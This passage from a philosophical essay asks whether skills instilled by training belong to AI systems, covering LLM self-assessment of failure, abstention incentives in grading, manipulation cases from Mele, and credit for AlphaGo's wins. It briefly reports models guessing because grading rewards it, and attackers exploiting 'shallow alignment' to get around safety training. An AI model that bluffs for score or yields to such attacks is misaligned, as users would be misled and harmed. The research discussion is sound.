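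Model A is calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing between tasks. Model C distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones exactly as well as Model B, but is far too confident about the hard ones. If a success earns a dollar and a failure costs a dollar, a task is worth attempting when the chance of success is above 50 per cent. B attempts only the easy tasks and earns $40. A and C attempt every task and earn $20 each.

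### Do language models know when they will fail?

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that real models are mostly like C. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances on 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. More capable models were not generally better at this, though within the Claude family they tended to be. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later ones may differ.

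Barkan and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning in this experiment, because a model that reasons at length could solve the task before estimating its chances. But the estimate and the attempt came from separate prompts, so the estimate couldn't guide the attempt. At best, this experiment tests whether a model can judge its chances, not whether it acts on the judgement.

In their second experiment, each model received nine offers of work in a row. For each offer, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It earned a dollar for each accepted task it solved and lost a dollar for each one it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, and left earlier offers and results in the context. Across 512 such sequences, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more often as the offers went on. By the fifth offer it was accepting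 about half, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even.

By Ryle's standard, Sonnet 3.5's behaviour looks a little like skill, since its later decisions took account of its earlier failures. But it had become more cautious in general without getting better at telling which tasks it could do, and its stated confidence fell only somewhat. All the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so bad decisions came mainly from bad estimates.

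In a third experiment, which resembles the mountaineer's crossing, ten models worked on multi-step software tasks and, after each use of a tool, estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing success from failure after they had finished than after the first step.

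How well models judge their own chances also depends on what they are asked. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found that their reports of effort and ability predicted success better than their stated confidence did, especially on harder tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models are fairly unreliable when they rate their own skill from a description of a task. Their probabilities for individual cases were also poorly calibrated, but in many tasks the predictions closer to 0 or 1 were more often right, so the probabilities could still help a user decide when to disregard the model.

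A model that is better at judging its chances on individual questions isn't necessarily better at judging its abilities overall. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), the language model Qwen3-4B had better-calibrated confidence on individual questions than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, but was worse at ranking seven kinds of task by how well it would do on them.

Training can improve self-assessment. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent when its stated confidence matches the outcome. In a text-based environment, the agent learned to tell earlier which tasks it would fail, without lowering its success rate, but it mostly did not learn which of several attempts at the same task would fail. Knowing which tasks it is likely to fail may be enough for choosing tasks, since Sosa requires only that a performance be likely enough to succeed. A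 player can know that she is in range without knowing whether this shot will go in. But this knowledge is not enough if something has already gone wrong in the current attempt, such as an early mistake that the agent hasn't noticed.

### Guessing and abstaining

Sometimes the competent response is to give no answer. Brogaard reports an example of Sosa's in which someone sees a car at dusk. The viewer can safely judge that it is a car but should suspend judgement about whether it is black, because dark blue cars look black in that light.

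In the OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that common ways of grading models discourage them from abstaining when they are unsure. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right on each of 100 questions would average 20 points and 80 errors if it guessed every time, and would score nothing if it always abstained. Developers who train or select models for high scores on such tests will therefore tend to get models that guess. Their remedy is to penalise errors and tell the model the penalty. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 per cent.

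If this is right, a model that always answers may still be able to tell which of its answers are doubtful. Its training may have given it no reason to withhold them, just as the patient at the eye test guesses because the test requires an answer, and the basketball player shoots from the halfway line because the clock is running out. We can test this by changing the penalty for wrong answers and checking whether the model starts to abstain, and whether it abstains on the questions it would have got wrong.

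### What good calibration would show

If future models were well calibrated on new tasks, could predict which ones they would fail, and declined those when failure would have serious consequences, they would reliably do much of what a player with good shot selection does. It would then be reasonable to credit them with a second-order competence, at least in the functional sense in which vision is a competence.

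Their successes might still not be apt. In the last section's example, a coding agent wrote a working program in 740 of 1,000 runs, but 20 of those programs passed only because two errors cancelled out. If the agent had put its chance of success at 74 per cent each time, it would have been perfectly calibrated. Calibration only compares confidence with the rate of success, so the 20 lucky passes count the same as the rest.

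A model could also estimate its chances well without judging its own abilities. If the same tasks are difficult for most models, it could do so by recognising which tasks look difficult. Another model, or an experienced programmer, might then predict its failures equally well. We could test whether a model is judging its own abilities by changing them. If it is, taking away its calculator should lower its confidence about long sums but leave its confidence about short ones roughly the same.

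Finally, we would need to know whether the estimate influences what the model does. In Barkan and colleagues' second experiment, decisions matched estimates, but both could have depended separately on how hard the task looked. To test this, a researcher could change the stated estimate from 80 to 20 per cent before the model decides, without changing anything else in the context. If the model still accepts the work, the estimate probably has no more influence on its decision than the player's judgement has on the toss of a coin.

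## Ownership: whether a skill instilled by training belongs to the system

Suppose a network wins at Go, copes with positions nobody has played before and can tell when it is likely to lose. Someone could accept all of this and still deny that the skill is the network's. People picked its data, objective and design because they wanted something that plays Go, and it plays Go because their plan worked. We can state this objection as an argument:

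1. The trainers' choices explain why the network has its disposition to succeed and what that disposition is for.
2. If other people's choices explain both of these things, the disposition is not its bearer's own competence.
3. So the network's skills are not its own.

Hakli and Mäkelä make a similar argument about moral responsibility in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. Drawing on the philosopher Alfred Mele, they argue that even if robots had all the capacities that moral agency usually requires, their history as products of engineering would undermine their autonomy, and therefore their responsibility. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) repeats the argument and also discusses whether people and robots could together form a group agent responsible for its actions. However, competence requires less than moral responsibility. A cat can be skilled at catching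 birds without being to blame for killing them, so the argument could succeed for responsibility but fail for skill.

The first premise is roughly true. Trainers don't choose everything about a network's abilities. Nanda and colleagues chose the sums for their small network, but they had to study its weights to learn that it adds using trigonometry. Their choices still explain why the network can add at all, which is all the objection requires. The argument therefore depends on the second premise.

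### Pupils, reflexes and brainwashed workers

Suppose a couple decide that their daughter will learn the violin. They hire a teacher, who chooses her pieces, corrects her bowing and wants her to become an orchestral player. Ten years later, these people's choices largely explain why she can play and what her playing is for, but the skill is hers, perhaps because she did her share by practising. That explanation is less plausible for a two-year-old who speaks Finnish, yet nobody infers that her Finnish belongs to her parents. She never set out to learn it, and she speaks Finnish rather than Swedish because of where her parents chose to live and what they chose to speak at home.

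Some of our abilities don't come from other people. We blink when something flies towards our eyes, and natural selection explains why we do this and what it is for. Sosa, whom Buhr and colleagues quote, accepts that there is "much basic competence that comes with our brains", such as the ability to wiggle one's ears or bend a forefinger. A defender of the argument can point out that natural selection makes no choices. But suppose a doctor had edited a gene in an embryo to prevent a hereditary eye disease. The child would see well because other people wanted her to, and her eyesight would still be as much her own as that of a brother who hadn't inherited the disease.

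The best evidence for the second premise comes from stories about manipulation. In one of Mele's cases, Beth is an academic whose dean wishes she worked harder. The dean hires psychologists to brainwash her, and they remove the values that were holding her back and turn her into a highly motivated and productive scholar. Intuitively, her new zeal isn't really hers. *Manipulated Agents*, Wenzel's review of Mele's 2019 book of the same name, describes a more drastic pair of cases. Sally has always been good and Chuck has always been bad, until manipulators make Sally's values match Chuck's for a day. Both then do the same bad thing, in much the same state of mind. Mele holds Chuck responsible for it but not Sally, and Wenzel agrees.

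However, these manipulators changed what their victims wanted, not what they could do. Beth could already do research. If the psychologists had instead put knowledge of ancient Greek into her brain, it would be very odd to say that somebody else was reading when she picked up Homer. We wouldn't admire her for learning Greek, since she never studied it, but we would have to admit she could read it. The stories therefore support the second premise much better for values than for skills.

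Even for values, Mele's own principle is narrower than the premise. In Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, he says that a person is not responsible for an action when four things are true:

- For years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
- The person was responsible for having those values.
- Manipulators then suddenly replaced them, without the person's consent, with values that made the action attractive.
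- After the change, the person either couldn't bring themselves to do otherwise, or could do so only because of other implanted values.

A network that has just finished its initial training doesn't meet the first two conditions, because it had no earlier values for anyone to override. It is more like Ernie, another of Mele's characters. A being with superhuman powers creates Ernie as a zygote, intending him to commit a certain crime thirty years later. Mele hasn't decided whether Ernie is responsible, and Wenzel reports that people's intuitions depend on how much power the designer has over the distant future. So anyone who argues from a robot's engineered origins has to show that being designed is as bad for autonomy as being overridden, which Mele doesn't claim.

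### A thermometer in the head

Keith Lehrer's story of Mr Truetemp suits the argument better because it concerns an ability. In Bayer's (2014) retelling in *Belief Ownership without Authorship*, a surgically implanted device gives Truetemp reliably true thoughts about the temperature. He has no evidence for or against having such a device. He is puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so obsessively, but he believes some of the thoughts. Lehrer holds that these beliefs are unjustified, and one might add that it is the device, not Truetemp, that knows how to tell the temperature.

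If Truetemp's belief is alien to him, it isn't because a surgeon gave him the ability behind it. Laurence BonJour's Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects, but he has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the president is in New York. His belief seems just as alien as Truetemp's, though nobody implanted anything in him. By contrast, when a deaf child learns to hear with an implant in her inner ear, she is the one who hears, even though surgeons gave her the ability on purpose.

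The second premise is therefore false. Other people's choices can completely explain a competence that still belongs to its bearer. But the cases of Truetemp and Norman suggest that a reliable ability can fail to be one's own for some other reason. Philosophers have looked for that reason in the person's current internal makeup, in how the ability arose, and in how it fits with the person's other abilities.

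### The present seat

On a structural view, a competence belongs to whatever contains its seat, however the seat got there. Sosa's definition of competence, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits this view because it requires a basis in the agent but sets no condition on how that basis arose. Harry Frankfurt held a similar view about responsibility. Frankfurt thought that if someone acts wholeheartedly on a desire that fits well enough with the rest of their mind, how they came to have the desire makes no difference to their responsibility.

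Davidson's Swampman is the usual test for views like this. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical duplicate of a person. Suppose the original was an expert archer. The duplicate has the same brain and muscles, so he would hit the target consistently from his first arrow. The structural view implies that he is an expert from the moment he appears, even though he has never practised and nobody has taught or designed him. This seems right, since anyone choosing an archery team would want him on it.

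Davidson denied that a Swampman would have any thoughts at first. If he was right, it couldn't intend to hit anything, and so couldn't act through skill. But his reason concerns what it takes to have thoughts, and it would apply equally to a Swampman with no skills.

Sosa used Swampman against Alvin Plantinga, whose theory of knowledge requires our faculties to have a "design plan" that specifies how they are supposed to work. Swampman has no design plan, but Sosa thinks he could still have knowledge. According to *Plantinga, Sosa, and the Swampman*, Plantinga replied that Swampman may not be metaphysically possible, and that we would ascribe functions to him anyway.

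The case is also a problem for Sosa, who holds that vision is apt when it achieves an aim that comes from its function. If functions depend on history, as Ruth Millikan thinks, Swampman's eyes have no function yet, so there is nothing for them to succeed at. Sosa could adopt an account of function that ignores history, or he could say that history determines what a competence is for while its present seat determines whose it is. The second option is attractive for networks. Even if training gave a part of Karvonen's chess model the function of tracking the board, that part can still belong to the model.

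Buhr and colleagues raise a different problem, using a Swampman who starts with basic human competences but no beliefs. He looks around and forms true beliefs through good eyesight. Sosa can say that these beliefs are apt, which he would call animal knowledge. But they can't be fully apt, because that would require Swampman to judge that his skill, shape and situation were good enough. He has no beliefs about any of these, and no memories of past successes to base them on. In a second version, Swampman arrives intoxicated and sees everything double. He can feel and hear only one object where he sees two, so he works out that there is only one. Buhr and colleagues think Swampman knows this, and that Sosa can't explain how unless he counts checking one's beliefs for coherence as a basic competence. They see no reason why Sosa couldn't do so.

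Swampman's eyesight may still be his own, since a seat can provide a first-order competence at once. But the ability to judge one's own chances normally requires a record of past performance. The archer's duplicate is an intermediate case. He has never hit a target, but he seems to remember hitting thousands, and these false memories would give him an accurate idea of how well he shoots.

The main weakness of the structural view is that it counts Truetemp's device as his own because the device is in his head. One could deny that the device is part of Truetemp, but then something other than location must determine what is part of him. The view also seems too strict about skills whose seats are partly outside the body. Someone with a poor memory may get around town well with a notebook of directions. Unless we treat the notebook as part of his situation, the structural view implies that he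 lacks the skill of getting around town and that only the man and his notebook together have it.

### How the ability came about

John Fischer and Mark Ravizza think that people are responsible for an action only if they own the mechanism that produces it, and that they make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, they must see that their choices affect the world, regard themselves as fair targets for responses such as gratitude and resentment, and base these beliefs on suitable evidence. If the evidence has to include the results of their earlier actions, nobody can own a mechanism without the right sort of past.

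Mele doubts that a particular history is needed. He imagines Phil, a kind man who has long believed, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Overnight, surgeons give him the opposite belief without drawing on his experience. The next morning he spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and for once he thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would deny that he does, and even fewer would deny it because his opinion of himself came from surgery.

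Mele also describes "minutelings". Technicians grow a cloned human body for years without letting it wake, exercising its muscles every day. They then give it a copy of an actual person's whole psychology, including apparent memories, and it lives for a minute at most. Mele is undecided about whether a minuteling would be responsible for what it does. But if the technicians copied a concert pianist and sat the minuteling at a piano, it would presumably play beautifully, and it would be hard to say who else was playing well. A new copy of a trained network is similar in that it has never done anything before and its abilities come from training that finished before it existed.

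Epistemologists have borrowed Fischer and Ravizza's idea to explain what is wrong with Truetemp. *The Structure of Cognitive Agency* (Breyer 2015) uses the name "Taking Responsibility model" for a view Breyer first proposed with John Greco. On this view, a belief is a person's own only if it comes from a mechanism for which they have taken responsibility. To take responsibility, they must recognise themselves as the source of their beliefs, accept that others can fairly credit them with those beliefs, and have appropriate grounds for thinking so. Truetemp has never taken responsibility for the device, so the beliefs it produces are not his.

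Jennifer Duke-Yonge objected by extending the story. Truetemp discovers the device, learns that it is reliable and decides to have it removed. His doctors warn him that he will have random thoughts about the temperature for a while afterwards. They are lying and leave the device in. When the thoughts continue, he dismisses them as after-effects. The thoughts seem alien to him, even though he once took responsibility for the mechanism that produces them. Breyer answered that the warning gives Truetemp a reason to distrust the thoughts, and that by disowning them he has stopped taking responsibility.

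Bayer therefore changes the story again. This time the scientists erase Truetemp's memories of learning that the device was reliable, of deciding to remove it and of the warning. He no longer has any reason to distrust the thoughts, and he hasn't disowned them. He accepts them lazily, as he did at the start. He did once take responsibility for the device, but his beliefs about the temperature seem no more his own than they were before he discovered it.

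Breyer could reply that taking responsibility is a lasting state, and that Truetemp's ended when he lost his memories. Bayer worries that a requirement about the present would be too demanding, because we don't constantly claim our beliefs as our own. This worry seems answerable, since a person can believe something about themselves for years without thinking about it. But treating responsibility as a lasting state moves the requirement from the past to the present, so Truetemp's actions before the operation matter only if they left him with a suitable belief.

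Requiring the owner of a skill to take responsibility for it excludes far too many cases. Toddlers can walk before they have any view about what others may fairly credit to them. The patient at Sosa's eye test thinks he is guessing and doesn't accept credit for his eyesight, but he is still the one reading the letters. A Go network has no view of itself. A language model produces sentences about itself, but a developer can train it to produce almost any such sentence, so the output "I take responsibility for my arithmetic" would be very weak evidence about its arithmetic.

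A more modest historical condition would require the bearer to have helped form the skill. Kasirzadeh and McGeer's requirement of practice is one version. Under this condition, a language model would have a stronger claim to skills from reinforcement learning, where its own attempts affect what it learns, than to skills from initial training, even though initial training supplies most of what it can do. The condition would also exclude the Swampman archer, the minuteling pianist and the child with the edited gene, all of whom seem to have their abilities.

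### Fitting in with other abilities

Greco explains Truetemp in terms of integration. A belief comes from a person's intellectual virtue only if the disposition that produced it works together with the other dispositions they use to seek the truth. Breyer develops this idea into what he calls the Structuralist model, which concerns how a person's abilities relate to one another as well as where those abilities are seated. He models it on Laura Ekstrom's account of moral agency, in which a desire is a person's own if it has come through critical evaluation and fits with their other evaluated desires.

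In Breyer's model, a mechanism that produces beliefs is a person's own only if it meets five conditions:

- It is attuned to the truth.
- It operates when the person is motivated to believe the truth.
- It belongs to a system whose parts support one another.
- It is sensitive to evidence against the beliefs it produces.
- It is psychologically comfortable, so that its products don't feel alien.

A belief can be a person's own even when it conflicts with their other beliefs, if the faculties that produced it work together. In Breyer's example, God appears to Annie, an atheist, and her new belief contradicts nearly everything she thought before.

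Breyer's case of Samuel shows how integration can fail unnoticed. Samuel recognises his friend Sarah when her face is almost expressionless, but has trouble when she smiles or frowns, because the mechanisms that recognise faces and those that recognise emotions aren't working together. Both sets of mechanisms operate below awareness, and Breyer holds that Samuel's cognitive agency is impaired even before he feels that anything is wrong.

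Breyer has a reason to require integration apart from the Truetemp case, since a person whose faculties work against one another is normally less likely to reach the truth. Of the three conditions, integration also best explains our reactions to the cases. Truetemp's temperature thoughts don't respond to anything else he knows, and he can't make sense of them. The child with the implant combines what she hears with what she sees, notices when the implant is faulty and learns to talk by listening to herself. If Truetemp began to compare his thoughts with thermometers, dress according to them and distrust them when he had a fever, they would gradually become his.

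Requiring comfort is a mistake, at least for skills. An experienced translator may feel that the right words come from nowhere, and may be uneasy about it for her whole career, but she is still a good translator. We also can't apply this requirement to networks unless we know whether they feel anything. We can instead use a functional requirement, that the rest of the system uses the mechanism's output rather than treating it as noise.

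Breyer's main doubt is whether integration is enough. Gary Watson argued that we can evaluate someone as an agent only if their conduct expresses commitments and concerns, since otherwise we are just tracing an effect to a property of a thing. Breyer's model requires only the general motivation to believe the truth that everyone has by default, and he leaves open whether that is enough. Watson's point is persuasive for blame but less so for skill, because we can credit a cat's catch to the cat without asking what the cat is committed to.

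Requiring integration would also exclude some human abilities. People blink when a ball hits the window in front of them, even if they know the glass will protect them. Some people can name the day of the week for any date but have no idea how they do it and use the ability for nothing else. It would be wrong to deny that these abilities are theirs. Both are partly integrated, since the blink serves the rest of the body by protecting the eyes, and the person who names the day is answering a question they have understood. It seems best to treat integration as a matter of degree, so that a person's blink is less fully their own than their driving, and Truetemp's thermometer is even less fully his own.

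### Four abilities of a language model

The three conditions give different verdicts on the abilities that a language model can have.

| Ability | Structural: is the seat inside? | Historical: has the model taken responsibility for it? | Integration: does it work with the model's other abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, from the initial training | Yes | No | Largely, if other tasks use it |
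| A narrow skill from later training | Yes | No | It depends on what the training changed |
| A new operation, explained in the prompt | Only partly | No | Yes, for that conversation |
| Long sums, with an external calculator | No | No | It depends on how the model uses the calculator |

Every entry in the historical column is the same because the condition requires a self-conception based on the model's own experience, and there is little reason to think current models have one. The answer would be the same for toddlers, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on that column.

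Abilities from initial training are generally well integrated, because a model learns them together and the same parts often serve several purposes. The part of Claude 3.5 Haiku that handles "6 plus 9" also helps it work out the year of a journal volume. Truetemp's device, by contrast, does one thing and is connected to nothing else. Some of these trained abilities can still be poorly integrated. A model that can check a sum when asked, but doesn't check the sums in its own answers, is a little like Samuel, who has both abilities he needs but can't combine them.

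When a prompt explains an invented operation, on the structural view the weights hold only the ability to follow the explanation. On the integration view, the operation can belong to the conversation as a whole, provided that the model can combine it with ordinary arithmetic, notice impossible results and correct its own mistakes. Similarly, a cook can follow a recipe competently and adapt it to the ingredients at hand, but may have forgotten it by the next day.

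The two views differ more sharply over the calculator. The structural view excludes it because it is outside the network. Palermos (2014) argues that integration can extend a person's cognitive character beyond the skin, to the artefacts they use and even the people they work with. He thinks we need this to account for knowledge that comes from scientific instruments or research teams. Suppose one model copies whatever the calculator returns, and another estimates the answer first and repeats the calculation if the result is far too large. Both will get most long sums right. The second model and its calculator form a system that catches some of its own mistakes, which gives it a much better claim to be good at long sums. The first model is closer to Truetemp, because it accepts the calculator's figures without any idea whether to trust them.

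### How deep later training goes

Whether a skill from later training is integrated depends on what that training changes inside the network.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied the question mainly with small transformers and artificial tasks, where they could examine the networks' workings. They found that later training rarely altered the underlying abilities. It typically added a thin "wrapper" that changed how the network used them, which could make an ability seem lost when it was still there. The network began to use a hidden ability again after a few steps of further training on a task that needed it.

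Something similar may happen when developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on problems with checkable answers before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts. This suggests that the training made the models choose good methods more often without giving them new ones. But in *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it then solved some problems that the original model failed in every attempt. How much later training adds seems to depend on how long it lasts and what it covers, and larger models may behave differently.

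Even if later training only makes a model use its existing methods more often, it may still raise a disposition above Sosa's threshold for competence. A model that solves a type of problem once in 200 attempts is far below any sensible threshold, though it may be able to perform every step of the solution. If training raises its success rate to 80 per cent, the model has gained a competence. The new competence is also likely to be well integrated, because it consists of abilities that the model already used together in other tasks.

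Beth is a good comparison, however, for a wrapper that merely switches an existing ability on or off. Her psychologists changed only how often she used her existing ability to do research. Similarly, if a company trains a model that can already write French to answer every question in French, the skill comes from the initial training and only the tendency to use it is new. That the tendency is a foreign addition does not show that the skill is one too.

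It is less clear whether the new tendency is the model's own. Mele describes a badly behaved little boy, Mike, whose values are replaced by manipulators while he sleeps with those of a much nicer child. The next morning, Mike is kind to a playmate. Mele is strongly disinclined to hold him responsible for that kindness. Michael McKenna argues that young children's starting values are "dumb luck", so it doesn't matter how they got them. Mele replies that even a small child has usually had some control over its values, by learning from what happened when it misbehaved. A language model had no comparable control over its initial training. McKenna's position therefore seems better for models, and tendencies from later training are no less a model's own than the ones they replaced, at least as far as their history is concerned.

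Skills instilled by training may still be poorly integrated. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, reports Raphaël Millière's complaint that current methods produce only "shallow alignment". Training teaches a model to refuse certain requests and repeat certain phrases about safety, but not to reason about what to do when honesty conflicts with avoiding harm. Attackers can exploit such conflicts to get around the training. This argument is based on how models fail, not on measurements of what training changed inside them, but it describes the kind of isolation that the integration view predicts. KataGo's repairs seem to have left it with similarly isolated skills, each good only for particular kinds of ring.

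Fleig-Goldstein proposes a test that ignores how a system acquired its abilities. He thinks a system is committed to a goal if, when its internal limits change, it can switch to a suitable strategy and keep performing as well as its resources allow. He intends this as a condition for accountability, but we can also use it to check whether a trained skill is integrated. Suppose later training has taught a model to write out long sums in full, and we then limit it to a few lines of working. If the skill is isolated, the model may start the usual layout and run out of room, whereas if the skill is integrated, the model may switch to a shorter method or give an approximate answer and label it as rough, even though its trainers never showed it what to do with so little space.

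## Credit: what the trainers' own competence explains

The people who train a network are skilled at choosing data, setting objectives and noticing when a training run is going wrong, and the network often succeeds because of these skills. Even if the network's skill is its own, its trainers may deserve some of the credit for its success. We need to know what they get credit for, and whether this leaves less credit for the network.

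### Three kinds of credit

When a knife slices a ripe tomato cleanly, its sharpness deserves some of the credit, but only in the sense that it helps explain the clean slice. A thing can have this causal credit without attempting anything.

Credit for an achievement is harder to get. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises an account on which an achievement is a difficult process, carried out competently, that culminates in a product. Climbing Everest qualifies, but taking a helicopter to the summit doesn't, although both end in the same place.

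Moral responsibility is different again, because it makes someone a proper target for moral praise or blame. Sosa, interviewed by Marshall in *the virtue epistemologist*, describes an assassin who shoots with great skill and picks his moment well. His shot may be fully apt, but it is still a horrible murder.

Sosa's notion of credit falls between causal credit and credit for an achievement. A success is to someone's credit if it manifests their competence, however easy it was. An adult who adds 3 and 5 gets this sort of credit, though the answer isn't an achievement. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio write in *The Cake Theory of Credit* that virtue epistemologists think of credit as attributability, meaning the success is the agent's own doing. An agent can have this sort of credit without being accountable to anyone for what it did.

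Pavese (2024), in *Knowledge, skills, and creditability*, suggests that some competences may not earn credit. In her clearest examples of competences that do earn credit, the agent has acquired the competence and actively exercises it. Blinking at a threat is a reliable reflex, but nobody has to learn it. Habits are acquired, but psychologists define habitual behaviour as behaviour that doesn't change when the goal changes. For example, a driver in a car with the steering wheel on the other side may reach for the gear stick and find the door. By this definition, a Go program that can only play to win has something like a habit, even if it responds well to new positions. A language model that can also play badly on request, to let a child win, comes closer to having a skill.

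### The match against Lee Sedol

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, in four games out of five. AlphaGo's makers designed its networks and its search, chose the expert games it first learned from and decided how its self-play would work. Some of them played Go well, but none could have beaten Lee.

Aja Huang, a strong amateur who had helped to write AlphaGo, sat across the board from the world champion and placed the program's stones. Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, asks whether Huang had in effect gained the ability to play better than the champion. Nyholm considers Andy Clark and David Chalmers's "extended mind" thesis, which holds that a person and a tool can form a single cognitive system. Both parts must play an active causal role and help to regulate behaviour, and the system must be less capable without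 the tool. Huang and AlphaGo arguably met these conditions during the match.

Even if they did, the competence to play Go at that level belonged at most to the pair. Any colleague who could read the program's output could have replaced Huang without changing the result, whereas a weaker program would probably have lost. In the interview with Marshall, Sosa quotes Aristotle's point that someone can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or under another person's supervision, but to be proficient they must produce it from their own knowledge of grammar. Sosa says this is in effect his concept of aptness. Huang likewise placed stones on excellent points under AlphaGo's supervision, so he manifested a competence to put stones where the screen indicated, but not a competence to beat Lee.

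AlphaGo had no such supervisor during the games. In the second game, it made a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. The Prindle Institute reports that DeepMind's Silver said the program "really discovered this for itself", through introspection and analysis. "Introspection" overstates what a search does, but Silver was right that nobody at DeepMind had picked the move. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, conclude that the programmers were not in any meaningful sense responsible for AlphaGo's specific successful moves.

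Danaher and Nyholm also think that AlphaGo's designers achieved less because they didn't have to work out good strategies or write them into the program. This seems to judge them by the wrong task, since they were trying to make something that could find good strategies, which was hard. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* judges their work better, by comparing AlphaGo's strength with that of earlier Go programs. It finds the result impressive but somewhat less sudden than it looked at the time. We compare Lee with other players and the designers with other designers, and someone can be outstanding at designing Go programs but mediocre at playing Go, or the reverse.

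### Was the victory AlphaGo's achievement?

Phillip Kieval argues in *Artificial achievements* (2023) that AlphaGo's victory has the essential features of an achievement as Bradford describes them, and is directly attributable to the system. He emphasises that systems like AlphaGo often succeed through novel and insightful processes that even their designers can't follow.

Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that AlphaGo meets either of Bradford's conditions. Bradford holds that someone causes an outcome competently if they have enough justified true beliefs about what they are doing. Karlan finds it implausible on many accounts that AlphaGo has the beliefs and desires it would need to act for reasons. But he says in a footnote that he isn't persuaded by Bradford's belief-based account of competence, and prefers one based on the agent's capacities and dispositions,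 like Sosa's. AlphaGo is much more likely to count as competent on that kind of account, because it was reliably strong across an enormous range of positions, and its search and its estimates of who was winning explain why.

The choice between these accounts also bears on Sosa and Greco's claim that knowledge is an achievement. Bradford objects that this would be circular, because achievement requires competence and competence, in her view, is a form of knowledge. Sosa can avoid the circle by defining competence as a disposition to succeed, which also allows for competent systems that know nothing.

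Karlan's objection about difficulty is stronger. He points out that AlphaGo can play millions of games in the time a person takes to play tens or hundreds, and says that playing Go may be the easiest thing in the world for it. Bradford connects difficulty with effort, and there are several things we could mean by an effort of AlphaGo's:

- If effort means pushing on when one badly wants to stop, as a marathon runner does, there is no reason to think that AlphaGo made any.
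- If effort means using resources, AlphaGo made plenty, since its training and its search required a great deal of computation. But a kettle also uses more energy to boil more water, and boiling a full kettle isn't an achievement of the kettle's.
- We could measure difficulty by the effort that other competitors would need. Beating Lee was then extremely difficult, but by the same measure it is extremely difficult for a forklift truck to lift a piano.

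None of these gives Kieval quite what he needs. The first makes the victory too easy for AlphaGo. By the other two, kettles and forklifts perform difficult feats, so only the competence condition can exclude them. One could also drop the requirement of effort. Danaher and Nyholm count effort as one consideration among several, and say that an opera by Mozart might be no less an achievement if it took him less effort than a lesser composer would need. But they define achievements as the results of human activity, so they can't help Kieval directly.

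It therefore seems doubtful that the victory was AlphaGo's achievement in Bradford's sense. But Sosa's notion of credit doesn't require difficulty. If AlphaGo had the functional aim of winning and won through its competence, its wins were apt even if they took no effort.

Kieval himself raises a further problem. Bradford thinks achievements are valuable in themselves because they exercise distinctively human capacities, so an artificial achievement might have no value of this kind. Sharadin (2023), in *Coopting Artificial Achievement*, is more optimistic, since many people can benefit from the results at once without using them up. The two views are compatible, because a good prediction of a protein's structure is useful to biologists whether or not the system produced it in an admirable way.

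### Two competences in one success

DeepMind's team was competent at making strong Go programs, and AlphaGo was competent at playing Go. Suppose an engineer mistypes a setting, and the mistake happens to produce a far stronger network than anyone knew how to make. The network then beats a champion by playing superbly. The win manifests the network's competence at Go, even though the engineer made the network by luck. Now suppose the team makes an excellent program on purpose, but the champion falls ill and forfeits the match. The team deserves credit for the program, but the win manifests neither the program's competence nor the team's.

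In the actual match, each win seems to have manifested both the team's competence and AlphaGo's. The team wanted to make a program that would beat Lee by playing well, and it succeeded. The team deserves credit for this only if AlphaGo won through its own competence, because a lucky win wouldn't have shown that the team had made a strong program. So the team's credit depends on the program's, and we can't give the team more credit by denying the program's competence. The program's credit doesn't depend on the team's in the same way, as the mistyped setting shows.

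This conflicts with what Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio call the Cake Theory of credit, which they find in much of virtue epistemology, including Sosa's. On this theory, responsibility for a success has a fixed size, like a cake, and an agent deserves credit only if its competence accounts for a big enough slice. If the makers take a large slice of the responsibility for AlphaGo's victory, there may not be enough left for AlphaGo to deserve credit.

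Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio reject the theory because of cases like this one. Aino has promised to meet a friend at Shibuya station in Tokyo at noon. She knows that the metro is complicated, so she leaves plenty of time. She can't work out the route from the maps, so she asks local people for directions along the way. More than ten strangers help her, and after 90 minutes she arrives on time. Their help explains a great deal of her success, but she deserves just as much credit for keeping her promise as if she had found the way alone with a map.

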